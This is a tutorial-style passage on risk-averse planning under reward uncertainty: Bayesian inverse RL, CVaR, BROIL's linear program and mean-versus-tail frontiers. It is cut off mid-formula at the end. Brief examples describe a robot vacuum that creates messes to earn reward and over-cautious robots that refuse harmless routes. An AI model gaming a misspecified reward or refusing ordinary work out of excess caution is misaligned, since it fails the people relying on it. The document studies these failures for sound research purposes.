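# Trading expected return against worst-case return when the reward function is uncertain

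## What is being traded against what?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (any program that acts in an environment) learns from a numerical score. A reward function assigns this score to each action in each situation, or state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probabilities of choosing each of several actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Chance makes runs of the same policy differ, so researchers judge a policy by its average return over many runs. They call the combination of states, actions, chance and rewards a Markov decision process.

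The textbook version of the problem assumes a known reward function, but in practice someone has to supply it, and people are bad at writing down what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt paths and grass lawns, without thinking of lava. When the robot meets lava, the reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in. Engineers can instead have the robot infer a reward function from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The reward function is still uncertain, because infinitely many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, as *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL; Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) points out.

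The agent therefore has several candidate reward functions, called reward hypotheses. If it has to act before anyone settles which hypothesis is right, it can aim to do well on average over all of them or to do tolerably under the worst of them. These aims often lead to different policies.

### Where the probabilities come from

"On average" only makes sense if each hypothesis has a probability. The usual way to get one is Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each reward hypothesis before any evidence, and updates it on demonstrations $D$ to get the reward posterior:

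$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The missing piece is $P(D \mid R)$, the probability that a demonstrator who cared about $R$ would have acted as this one did. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, fills it in by assuming that the demonstrator mostly picks good actions and sometimes slips. In state $s$ the demonstrator picks action $a$ with probability

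$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s,a')\big)}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrated steps gives $P(D \mid R)$. $Q_R(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally for $R$ from then on, and $\beta$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random, so the demonstrations provide no information. At $\beta = 10$, the value Brown and colleagues used, an action whose $Q$-value is 0.1 higher than its only rival is about 2.7 times as likely. A hypothesis gains probability when the demonstrated actions look good under it. Brown and Niekum (2017) note in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method tolerates imperfect demonstrators, because the model allows for mistakes, and that it also works with partial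 demonstrations.

Nobody computes this posterior exactly for a realistic problem. Brown and colleagues sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its probability. In their experiment with demonstrations, they drew 2,000 reward functions and gave each the same probability. An algorithm therefore normally represents the posterior as a finite list of reward functions, which affects how one defines the tail.

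Demonstrations are not the only evidence about the reward function. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021), the successor to BROIL, also mentions people's preferences between demonstrations, experience with earlier tasks, and a hand-written reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* uses the last of these, treating the reward function an engineer wrote as evidence about what she wanted in the setting she had in mind. In the paper's example, her training environment contained no lava, so a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there, and both should stay probable. One can also write down a prior without such evidence. Brown and colleagues did this for a factory problem, using a gamma distribution, which has a long tail of large costs, to model the unknown cost of leaving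 an ageing machine alone.

Everything below depends on this list of hypotheses and their probabilities. If nothing on the list resembles the true reward, neither the average nor the worst case will reflect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect their own method to perform well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

### Three routes and four ways to score them

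Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a field with a strip of tall grass in the middle. The grass is harmless with probability 0.9 and hides holes with probability 0.1. Assume the holes add a penalty for driving on grass but don't change how the robot moves, so the uncertainty is only about reward. The robot can drive straight through, skirt the edge of the grass, or take a detour that avoids grass altogether.

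| Route | Return if grass is harmless (0.9) | Return if grass hides holes (0.1) | Expected return | Tail return at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 10 | −40 | 5 | −40 |
| Edge | 6 | −6 | 4.8 | −6 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The expected return, or mean, is the sum of the returns under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's probability. Through has the highest mean of the three, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. The worst-case return is the lowest return under any hypothesis, however improbable. Detour has the highest worst-case return, 4.

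Between these lie measures of the bad tail. Fix a risk level α between 0 and 1 and look at the worst 1 − α share of the hypotheses, by probability. At α = 0.9 that is the worst tenth. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the threshold of this tail. Brown and colleagues define it as the highest return that the policy reaches with probability at least α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

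Through returns at least 10 with probability 0.9, so at α = 0.9 its value at risk is 10, and it looks like the safest of the three routes. At α = 0.91, its value at risk drops to −40. The drop is this abrupt because there are only two hypotheses, but the underlying defect is general. Value at risk marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how bad the returns inside it are. If the penalty for holes were 4,000 instead of 40, Through's value at risk at α = 0.9 would still be 10. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) argue in *Expected Shortfall* that value at risk gives the smallest loss in the worst A% of cases, when a risk manager would naturally want the average loss in those cases.

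That average is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Acerbi and Tasche call expected shortfall. For a list of reward hypotheses, it is the policy's average return over the worst 1 − α share of them, or its tail return for short. CVaR is also easier to optimise than value at risk, because it leads to a convex problem that standard solvers handle. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*, showed that some problems of the value-at-risk type can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. Brown and colleagues cite them for the result that optimising value at risk under an uncertain reward is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

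One has to be careful with the formula. The definition that comes to mind first is "the average return, given that the return is no higher than the value at risk". For smooth distributions it works. For Through at α = 0.9 the value at risk is 10, every outcome is no higher than 10, and the formula gives the overall mean, 5. The tail has swallowed the whole distribution. Brown and colleagues therefore use a version due to Rockafellar and Uryasev that is correct for lists as well:

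$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\sigma - X)\big]\right).$$

Here σ is a trial threshold. The formula divides the average shortfall below σ by the tail probability, subtracts the result from σ, and takes the largest value over all σ. At σ = 10, Through has a shortfall of 50 with probability 0.1, which averages to 5. Dividing by 0.1 gives 50, and 10 − 50 = −40. No other σ gives a higher value, so the tail return is −40, which is Through's return under the one hypothesis that makes up the worst tenth. With α = 0.8, the worst fifth would be half holes and half harmless grass, and Through would get (−40 + 10)/2 = −15.

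At α = 0.9, tail return equals worst-case return for all three routes, but only because the bad hypothesis has probability 0.1, exactly the size of the tail. If the probability of holes drops to 0.001, Detour still has the best worst case, since the worst case doesn't depend on probabilities. But the worst tenth now consists almost entirely of cases where the grass is harmless, so Through has the highest tail return, 9.5.

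Papers use different notation for the tail, which makes their results easy to misread. For Brown and colleagues, a larger α means more caution, and α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) follows the same convention. Acerbi and Tasche use α for the tail share itself, so their α = 0.05 describes the same tail. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also does this, defining the tail as the returns below the α-quantile. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) call the tail share τ. The sign can also differ. Finance papers measure losses, as do Löhr and colleagues for most of their paper, so a high CVaR is bad there and good in BROIL.

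### Ignorance about the reward is not bad luck

Not knowing whether the grass hides holes is different from not knowing how a coin will land. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Each flip helps us estimate the bias, but the next flip stays just as random no matter how many we have seen. Researchers call uncertainty about the bias epistemic and the randomness of the flip aleatoric.

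A planner can be averse to chance or to ignorance, depending on the order of two operations. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a utility function $U$ that penalizes low values more than it rewards high ones. A planner guards against chance by applying $U$ to the return of each run and then averaging. It guards against ignorance by first averaging the return over runs within each candidate model of the world, then applying $U$ to those averages. They define a CVaR over models in the same way. BROIL takes the second approach, with reward functions as the candidates. Javed and colleagues specify that the random quantity whose tail they measure is the policy's expected return under an uncertain reward function.

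Returns are therefore averaged over trips before the tail is taken. Suppose Detour crosses a road, and that under both hypotheses nine trips in ten return 10 while one in ten ends in a collision worth −50. Its average is still 9 − 5 = 4 under each hypothesis, so its tail return is still 4 and does not reflect the risk of collision. A high tail return means that the policy does acceptably *on average* even if the reward function is one of the bad ones, but it does not protect against a single unlucky trip.

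Löhr and colleagues built a small driving task that shows both gaps. A short road through three hazardous cells has a better expected return than a safe detour, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. The planner works from a fixed dataset that includes only a few visits to each hazardous cell. One agent minimised the CVaR of its losses over chance outcomes, using its best estimate of the crash probability. When the data contained no crash, that estimate was zero, so the agent detected no tail risk and took the short road. Another agent, which considered every crash probability compatible with the data and also applied the tail criterion, never crashed.

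The reverse failure follows from the definitions. If a BROIL-style planner is given the exact reward function and the 27% crash rate, only one reward hypothesis remains. Tail return then equals expected return, and the planner takes the short road because its average return is higher. Some methods, including the one in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025), target both problems together. BROIL does not, and its results shouldn't be read as if it did.

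### The frontier

Now plot the three routes, with tail return on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical. Through sits far to the left at (−40, 5), the highest of the three. Edge is a long way to its right and barely lower, at (−6, 4.8). Detour is a little further right and clearly lower, at (4, 4). Moving from Through to Edge costs 0.2 of expected return and buys 34 of tail return. Moving on from Edge to Detour costs 0.8 and buys only 10, so each unit of tail return is now about fourteen times as expensive. (A point where the price worsens sharply like this is a knee.)

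If the robot can only choose among these three routes, all of them are on the frontier, because no alternative to any of them improves one measure without worsening the other. A fourth route that returned 5 on harmless grass and −20 if there were holes would have a mean of 2.5 and a tail return of −20. Detour beats it on both measures, so it is a dominated policy and lies below the frontier, even though it outscores Detour on harmless grass, 5 to 4. Dominance here compares only the mean and the tail return, so one policy can dominate another without doing better under every hypothesis.

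The choice of route along the frontier depends on how much someone cares about the mean relative to the tail. Someone who cares only about the mean picks Through, someone who cares only about the tail picks Detour, and someone who cares about both may pick Edge.

### The case against each extreme

Maximising expected return ignores uncertainty about the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that planning for the expected reward is equivalent to planning with one reward function, the mean of the posterior distribution. A robot that does this behaves as if it were certain that the mean was correct.

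Choosing by the mean has a decent defence. If the holes are as bad as −40 and their probability is 0.1, then the mean of 5 already includes the danger at its proper weight, and Through is better by 0.2. But errors about the reward don't average out over repeated trips as bad luck does. If the grass hides holes on one trip, it hides them on the next, so unless somebody corrects the robot, its owner gets either about 10 every time or about −40 every time, and never 5. The defence also needs the probabilities to be right, and they came from an assumed model of how demonstrators make mistakes.

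Brown and colleagues illustrate the danger of a wrong reward with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The robot learns that sucking up dirt is good, so it makes messes to have more to clean. The example is a case against trusting any single mistaken reward function, however it was produced. It counts against using the mean insofar as the mean is itself a single reward function: if most of the posterior probability is on rewards for collecting dirt and only a little is on rewards for a clean floor, the mean will also reward making messes. Brown and colleagues object more directly that the performance of risk-neutral policies can vary widely, which is undesirable in medicine or driving.

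In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' gridworld experiments, a robot that planned against the worst reward function in its posterior largely avoided lava that its designer had never mentioned. But they note that such a robot avoids whatever is unfamiliar, including good things, "like a giant pot of gold". Brown and colleagues give the similar example of a robot that refuses to cross a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. Since the worst case ignores probabilities, one far-fetched hypothesis is enough to rule out a policy, and adding hypotheses can never raise a policy's worst-case return.

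Replacing the strict worst case with tail return solves the problem of far-fetched hypotheses, as the calculation with a 0.001 probability of holes showed. But Brown and colleagues warn that a planner that ignores expected return and considers only unlikely events can still behave absurdly, like an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. They cite a 2018 press item about a Waymo car on an on-ramp, which illustrates excessive caution but isn't evidence of what a CVaR planner would do. The logic holds without the anecdote, because staying on the ramp has a tolerable return in the worst tenth of cases but never gets the passengers to their destination.

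The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Brown and colleagues compare a car that detects an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner can more or less carry on. A method with a fixed level of risk aversion will be wrong for at least one of them, so BROIL maximises a weighted sum of expected return and tail return, and lets the user set the weight.

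## How is the whole frontier computed?

A linear program computes BROIL's policy exactly when the environment is small enough to list every state and the probabilities of moving between states are known. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits, and standard software solves it reliably. Each solution gives the best policy for one weight λ on the mean, which is one point on the frontier. Finding other points requires solving the program again with different settings.

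### Describing a policy by where it spends its time

The return isn't a linear function of the policy's action probabilities, which are the obvious variables for such a program. For example, a robot might earn 1 for every step it spends in a room and nothing once it leaves. If it stays with probability q at each step, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9q), which is 1 at q = 0, about 1.8 at q = 0.5 and 10 at q = 1. With more states, the return also depends on products of action probabilities from different states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, works through a five-state example and notes that the problem in this form is not an easy convex optimisation problem.

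It becomes easy if one describes a policy by its occupancies. The occupancy u(s,a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as $\gamma^t$, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 for the robot in the room). The return under reward hypothesis $R_i$ is then a plain weighted sum:

$$\rho_i(u) = \sum_{s,a} R_i(s,a)\,u(s,a).$$

Not every list of numbers is a possible set of occupancies, since a robot can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For every state s′, the occupancies have to satisfy

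$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of starting in s′ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action a in state s leads there. The left side is the time spent in s′ and the right side is the flow into it. Adding these equations over all states shows that the occupancies always total 1/(1 − γ), or 20 at the discount factor of 0.95 that Brown and colleagues used.

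Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these flow constraints are the occupancies of some policy. In state s, that policy takes action a with probability u(s,a) divided by the total of u(s,a) over all actions. If the total is zero, the policy never visits s, and its action there can be chosen arbitrarily.

Reward hypotheses assign different rewards to a visit but share the same transitions. A policy therefore has the same occupancies under every hypothesis, and each hypothesis only adds another weighted sum of those occupancies.

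### Adding the tail

The strict worst case is the simplest to add. It needs one new variable, t, which is maximised subject to being no higher than the return under any hypothesis. CVaR relaxes this constraint. It lets returns fall below the threshold, now called σ, but penalises any shortfall.

The formula for tail return is a maximum over σ, so the planner can choose σ and the occupancies in a single maximisation. Raising σ by one unit gains one unit directly, but it also deepens the shortfall of every hypothesis whose return is below σ. The net gain is 1 − P(X < σ)/(1 − α), where X is the policy's return under a random hypothesis. Raising σ therefore increases the tail return until the hypotheses below σ have a combined probability of 1 − α. At that point σ is the edge of the tail, or the value at risk, which is why Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*,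 describe their technique as calculating value at risk and optimising CVaR at the same time. They developed it for investment portfolios, and in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) they covered distributions made up of scenarios or finite samples, which is the form a sampled reward posterior takes.

The shortfall max(0, σ − ρᵢ) has a kink at zero, and a linear program can't contain a kink. The standard remedy is to give each hypothesis its own shortfall variable $z_i$. With $p_i$ for the probability of hypothesis i, BROIL's program is

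$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \ \lambda \sum_i p_i\,\rho_i(u) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge \sigma - \rho_i(u),\quad z_i \ge 0,\quad u \ge 0,\quad \text{and the flow constraints.}$$

Because every $z_i$ lowers the objective, the solver makes it as small as the constraints allow, which is exactly the shortfall.

The main text of Brown and colleagues has a minus sign before the sum of shortfalls, but the standard form in their appendix has a plus sign, which must be a slip. With a plus, larger shortfalls would raise the objective, and since nothing limits them from above, the program would have no finite solution for any λ below 1.

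The parcel robot's program has only six variables. The robot makes one decision, so the three occupancies are the probabilities of taking Through, Edge and Detour, and the flow constraint makes them add up to 1. The other variables are two shortfalls, one for harmless grass and one for holes, and the threshold σ. Brown and colleagues' factory problem has four states, two actions and 2,000 sampled reward functions, so its program has eight occupancies, 2,000 shortfalls and one threshold. Nearly all of that program describes the uncertainty about the reward, because the problem has so few states and actions.

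Larger environments are still feasible. Brown and colleagues report an average of 119.34 seconds per solution on a 60-by-60 grid (3,600 states), using the standard solver in the Python library SciPy on a laptop. They compare this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size, but that method solves a different problem, guarding against chance when the reward is known. The 119 seconds also exclude the time spent sampling reward hypotheses. Sampling them by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning requires solving the environment again for each proposed reward function, which Brown and colleagues name as an obstacle in complex tasks.

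The same program handles baseline regret, which is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis, so higher is better. The demonstrator's return is subtracted from each $\rho_i(u)$. This shifts the mean term of the objective only by a constant, but it can change which hypotheses count as bad in the tail, because a hypothesis under which every policy does poorly no longer stands out. The demonstrator's occupancies are rarely known, so Brown and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of a cell, and estimate how often the demonstrator encountered each feature.

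### What kind of policy comes out

When the reward is known, some deterministic policy is always optimal. This no longer holds when the reward is uncertain, as a minimal example from Grand-Clément shows. A machine has two buttons. Under one hypothesis only the first button gives a reward of 1, and under the other only the second does. Always pressing the same button has a worst-case return of zero. Choosing a button by a fair coin toss at each step gives an expected reward of 0.5 per step under both hypotheses, or an expected discounted return of 10 at a discount factor of 0.95.

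In the model behind the linear program, a policy can't respond to the rewards it receives, so the frontier describes an agent that learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. If the agent in the example could see its rewards, it would know after one press which button gives reward, and could press that one from then on. Its return would be 0.5 + 19 = 19.5 under either hypothesis. The model fits a robot whose owner gives no further feedback, but the frontier understates what is possible for a robot that gets corrections along the way.

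The best policy can also depend on where the robot starts, which it need not do when the reward is known. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the rewards depend on an unknown quantity t between 0 and 1. In one room, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In a second room, the robot can take 0 for certain or gamble on 2t − 1. A robot that always starts in the second room gets the best worst case by refusing the gamble. If it starts in either room with equal probability, refusing leaves a worst case of 0, while gambling half the time gives an average of exactly 0.25 whatever t is. The gamble works as a hedge because its reward rises as the first room's falls. A frontier computed for one mix of starting states therefore doesn't apply to another.

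### The price that λ sets

Suppose the program returns a policy with mean M and tail return T for some λ above 0. Any other policy, with mean M′ and tail return T′, scores no higher on the weighted sum, so

$$\lambda M + (1-\lambda)T \;\ge\; \lambda M' + (1-\lambda)T'.$$

Rearranging gives

$$M - M' \;\ge\; \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,(T' - T).$$

If the other policy has a better tail return, its expected return is lower by at least (1 − λ)/λ for each unit of improvement. If its tail return is worse, its expected return is higher by at most (1 − λ)/λ for each unit of tail return given up. Where the frontier is smooth, both bounds hold with equality, so the exchange rate at the solution is exactly (1 − λ)/λ. At a corner, the exchange rate jumps, and (1 − λ)/λ lies between its values on the two sides.

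So λ = 0.5 means giving up at most one unit of mean return to gain one unit of tail return, and λ = 0.9 means giving up at most a ninth of a unit. For the parcel robot, switching from Through to Edge gives up about 0.006 units of mean return per unit of tail return gained, and switching from Edge to Detour gives up about 0.08. Setting (1 − λ)/λ equal to each of these rates gives the breakpoints, λ = 0.994 and λ = 0.926. The program returns Through above 0.994, Edge between the breakpoints, and Detour below 0.926.

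That window seems very narrow for a route that most people would consider. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, help explain it by proving that the soft-robust objective equals the policy's expected return after an adversary has shifted probability towards the hypotheses that are worst for that policy. Their λ is the weight on the tail. In BROIL's convention, the adversary must leave each hypothesis at least λ times its original probability and can raise it to at most (1 − λα)/(1 − α) times. They state the result for uncertain transitions, but it depends only on the returns and their probabilities, so it also holds for uncertain rewards.

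For the parcel robot at α = 0.9, the adversary raises the probability of holes from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9λ:

| λ | Highest price paid, (1 − λ)/λ | Effective probability of holes | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.19 | Detour |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.145 | Edge |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.109 | Edge |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.1045 | Through |

Edge is the best route for anyone who thinks the probability of holes is between about 10.5% and 16.7%. A weight of 0.5 amounts to acting as though holes were more likely than not, even though it sounds moderate.

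### Three ways to trace the curve

The usual way is to solve the program for a grid of λ values and plot the results. This needs no new software, but it can miss corners. With steps of 0.1, Detour wins at λ = 0.9 (a price of 0.111) and Through wins at λ = 1 (a price of 0). Edge never appears because it needs a price between 0.006 and 0.08. Spacing the grid evenly in λ makes it coarse at low prices, which is where the interesting trades are whenever tail returns vary much more than means do. Many of the solutions are also redundant, since all ten values from 0 to 0.9 give Detour. On the 3,600-state grid, eleven values of λ at 119 seconds each would take about 22 minutes.

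A better way to choose the values of λ is to start with the two ends of the frontier, Detour and Through, and solve at the λ where they tie, 44/45 or about 0.978. Both score 4 there, but the program finds Edge, which scores 4.56. The method then repeats this step for each neighbouring pair. Detour and Edge tie at 0.926, Edge and Through tie at 0.994, and no policy scores higher than the tied pair at either value. This proves that no corner is missing, and the whole method takes five solutions.

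Parametric linear programming does this systematically. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) applied it to a problem closely related to BROIL's. The planner has a nominal reward function, which is its best guess, and a set of possible reward functions without probabilities. It trades the return under the nominal reward against the worst-case return over the set, again using a weight λ.

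In Xu and Mannor's algorithm, λ appears only in the objective, so the set of allowed solutions is the same for every λ. For each λ, at least one corner of this set is optimal. The algorithm finds the best corner at λ = 0, then moves to the neighbouring corner that gains the most nominal return per unit of worst-case return lost. It repeats this until no move raises the nominal return. Applied to the parcel robot, with the mean in place of nominal return and tail return in place of the worst case, it would start at Detour. Moving to Edge gains 0.08 of mean per unit of tail return lost and moving to Through gains about 0.023, so it would go to Edge first and then to Through. Each move happens at a breakpoint, and the solution does not change between breakpoints. In theory the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Xu and Mannor say that the algorithm works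 well in practice.

The method was tested on a machine whose running cost is uncertain. The policy that minimizes only nominal cost has a nominal cost of about 16.8 and a worst-case cost of about 29.3. At the other end of the frontier, the policy has a nominal cost of 18.8 and a worst-case cost of 25.7. Accepting about 2 more units of nominal cost therefore reduces the worst-case cost by about 3.6, and the planner can see every trade-off in between before choosing a policy.

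In BROIL's program, too, λ appears only in the objective, so the same method works. Xu and Mannor's uncertainty set lets the reward in each state vary independently, so their worst case can combine the worst value for every state into a reward function that nobody considered plausible as a whole. BROIL's uncertainty set instead keeps each hypothesis intact. For example, if each hypothesis penalizes either red tiles or white tiles, but not both, BROIL never plans for a reward function that penalizes both.

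The third way does without λ. One sets a floor b, requires tail return to be at least b, and maximises the mean. The floor is one more linear constraint,

$$\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i \;\ge\; b,$$

so the problem remains a linear program, and sweeping b traces the curve. (Sweeping α instead would change what tail return measures, so it would not trace this curve.)

For the parcel robot, a floor of 0 gives a mixture of 60% Detour and 40% Edge. Its return is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−6) = 0 if the grass hides holes, and its mean is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 4.32. The floor applies to the average over trips, so if there are holes, the robot still gets −6 on two trips in five. No value of λ makes this mixture the only best choice. At λ = 0.926 it ties with Edge, Detour and every other mixture of the two, and at any other λ, another policy scores higher. A solver also reports how much the mean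 falls for each unit the floor is raised, here 0.08. Setting this exchange rate equal to (1 − λ)/λ gives λ = 0.926 again.

One advantage of floors is that people can state them in the same units as the return. Evenly spaced floors also give points evenly spaced along the tail axis, but they can still miss a corner. For example, floors ten units apart would give points at tail returns of −10 and 0, with means of 4.82 and 4.32, and a straight line between those points passes well below Edge. A floor above 4 has no solution because no policy has a tail return that high.

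The choice of method matters more if the robot may not randomise. Lobo and colleagues point out that randomising between treatments may be unethical outside a medical trial, and that it makes a deployed policy hard to evaluate. Without mixtures, a floor of 0 leaves only Detour, with a mean of 4. Now suppose a fourth route returns 4.9 on harmless grass and −1 if there are holes, for a mean of 4.31. None of the other three routes dominates it, but an even mixture of Edge and Detour would, with the same tail return and a mean of 4.4. When mixtures are forbidden, a floor of −1 selects the fourth route, but still no λ does, because Edge or Detour scores higher at every λ. A sweep over λ can therefore miss reasonable options for someone who needs a fixed rule. However, finding the best fixed rule in a large environment requires integer variables, which make the program much harder to solve.

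### Ties at the cautious end

At λ = 0 the program's objective does not include the mean, so policies that tie for the highest tail return are equally optimal for the program, even if one has a much better mean.

Suppose the parcel robot has a second detour that returns 4 if the grass hides holes and 4.2 if it is harmless. At α = 0.9 both detours have a tail return of 4, but the second has a mean of 4.18 against 4. The second therefore dominates the first, yet a solver at λ = 0 may return either. Grand-Clément calls a policy weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative is strictly better on every measure at once. The first detour is weakly Pareto optimal because no policy has a higher tail return, but it doesn't belong on the frontier. He proves that putting positive weight on every measure excludes such policies, and that a zero weight may allow them. These ties arise when two actions are equally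 good under the hypotheses in the tail but not under the remaining hypotheses.

The fix is to solve twice, first for the highest possible tail return and then for the highest mean among the policies that reach it. This is equivalent to setting the floor at its highest feasible value. Grand-Clément uses the same method to show that at least one of the policies with the best worst case is fully Pareto optimal, and Xu and Mannor build it into the first step of their algorithm. A very small positive λ also works if it is below the first breakpoint and large enough not to be lost in rounding. BROIL's published program has no tie-break, so its point at λ = 0 may lie below the true end of the frontier. The λ = 1 end has the same problem in reverse, since policies can tie on the mean and differ in the tail.

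### Why uncertain transitions are much harder

All of this depends on knowing the transition probabilities. Xu and Mannor give a small example of what goes wrong when they are uncertain. A run enters branch A or branch B with equal probability. Branch B always leads to a junction. Branch A leads to a reward of 10 under the nominal transitions but to the same junction under the worst ones. At the junction, a safe action gives a reward of 5, and a risky one gives 8 under the nominal transitions and 4 under the worst.

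Suppose nominal and worst-case return have equal weight. A robot that arrives through B should take the risky action, because the average of its nominal return of 8 and worst-case return of 4 is 6, which beats the safe action's 5. A robot can only arrive through A if the worst transitions hold, so there it should take the safe action, which returns 5 instead of 4. Because the best action in the same state depends on how the robot got there, a policy may need to remember its whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

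The linear program fails for a related reason. The flow constraints contain the transition probabilities, so the same policy has different occupancies under each hypothesis about transitions. Even the risk-neutral end of the frontier becomes hard to compute. Planning for the mean reward function is enough there when only the rewards are uncertain, but Grand-Clément notes that maximising the average return over just two transition models is NP-hard.

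Lobo and colleagues study the same weighted sum of mean and CVaR for this case, and show that maximising it is NP-hard here too. Their exact method uses a separate set of occupancies for each transition model and adds a binary variable for every state and action, which forces the policy to take the same action in a given state under every model. The method finds the best deterministic, memoryless policy, but only in small problems, so they use an approximation for larger ones.

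## Which settings move a policy along the frontier, and which redraw it?

Changing λ moves the planner along a fixed curve, because a policy's expected return and tail return don't depend on λ. The risk level α, the scale of each reward hypothesis, and the choice between measuring return and measuring baseline regret all change where a policy sits on the plot, so they can put policies on the frontier or take them off it.

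### Sweeping α instead of λ

Tail return is on the horizontal axis of the plot, and α determines what that axis measures. For the parcel robot, a lower α means a wider tail, which takes in more of the cases where the grass is harmless:

| α | Tail return of Through | Tail return of Edge | Tail return of Detour | Exchange rate, Through to Edge | Exchange rate, Edge to Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
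| 0.9 | −40 | −6 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −15 | 0 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.056 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.27 | Edge dominates Detour |

A weight of λ = 0.5 selects Detour at α = 0.9 but Edge at α = 0.5, so a value of λ means little without the value of α. At α = 0.2, Detour is no longer on the frontier because Edge has both a higher mean and a higher tail return. At α = 0, the tail is the whole distribution, so tail return equals expected return and only Through is left on the frontier.

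Some methods drop the mean from the objective and use α as their only control. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes this objective for risks that come from chance, where a smaller tail share should make the policy more cautious. It also works for the parcel robot, where a planner that maximises tail return alone picks Through for α below 0.05, Edge from 0.05 to 0.40, and Detour above 0.40. An α sweep therefore finds the same three routes here as a λ sweep.

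In general, though, the policies from an α sweep needn't share a frontier. Suppose another field has grass that is harmless with probability 0.8, hides mud with probability 0.1 and hides holes with probability 0.1. One route returns 5, 0 and −10 in these three cases, and a second route returns 5.5, −7 and −7. Both have a mean of 3. At α = 0.8 the tail consists of mud and holes, so the first route has a tail return of −5 and the second has −7. At α = 0.9 only the worst case counts, so the first route has −10 and the second still has −7. An α sweep therefore returns both routes, but they shouldn't be plotted as two points on one frontier, because at any given α one dominates the other, except at α ≈ 0.857, where they tie on both measures.

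### When λ and α are interchangeable

In the parcel example it makes no difference which of the two settings one uses. The soft-robust objective amounts to planning with a raised probability of holes, which at α = 0.9 is 1 − 0.9λ. A planner that maximises CVaR alone at tail share t = 1 − α also raises this probability, to 0.1/t, as long as t is at least 0.1. The two are equal when

$$\lambda = \frac{t - 0.1}{0.9\,t}.$$

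This gives λ = 0.926 at t = 0.6 and λ = 0.994 at t = 0.95, which are the breakpoints from the λ sweep.

The match is exact because there are only two hypotheses, so fixing the probability of holes also fixes the probability of harmless grass. With three or more hypotheses the match can fail, because CVaR alone gives no weight to a hypothesis outside the tail, whereas a positive λ gives every hypothesis at least λ times its original probability.

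The settings are also interchangeable when each policy's return follows a normal distribution over the reward hypotheses. This happens if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the posterior over the weights is jointly normal, because a policy's return is then a weighted sum of normal variables. If the return has mean m and standard deviation s,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = m - k\,s, \qquad k = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}q_\alpha^2\right),$$

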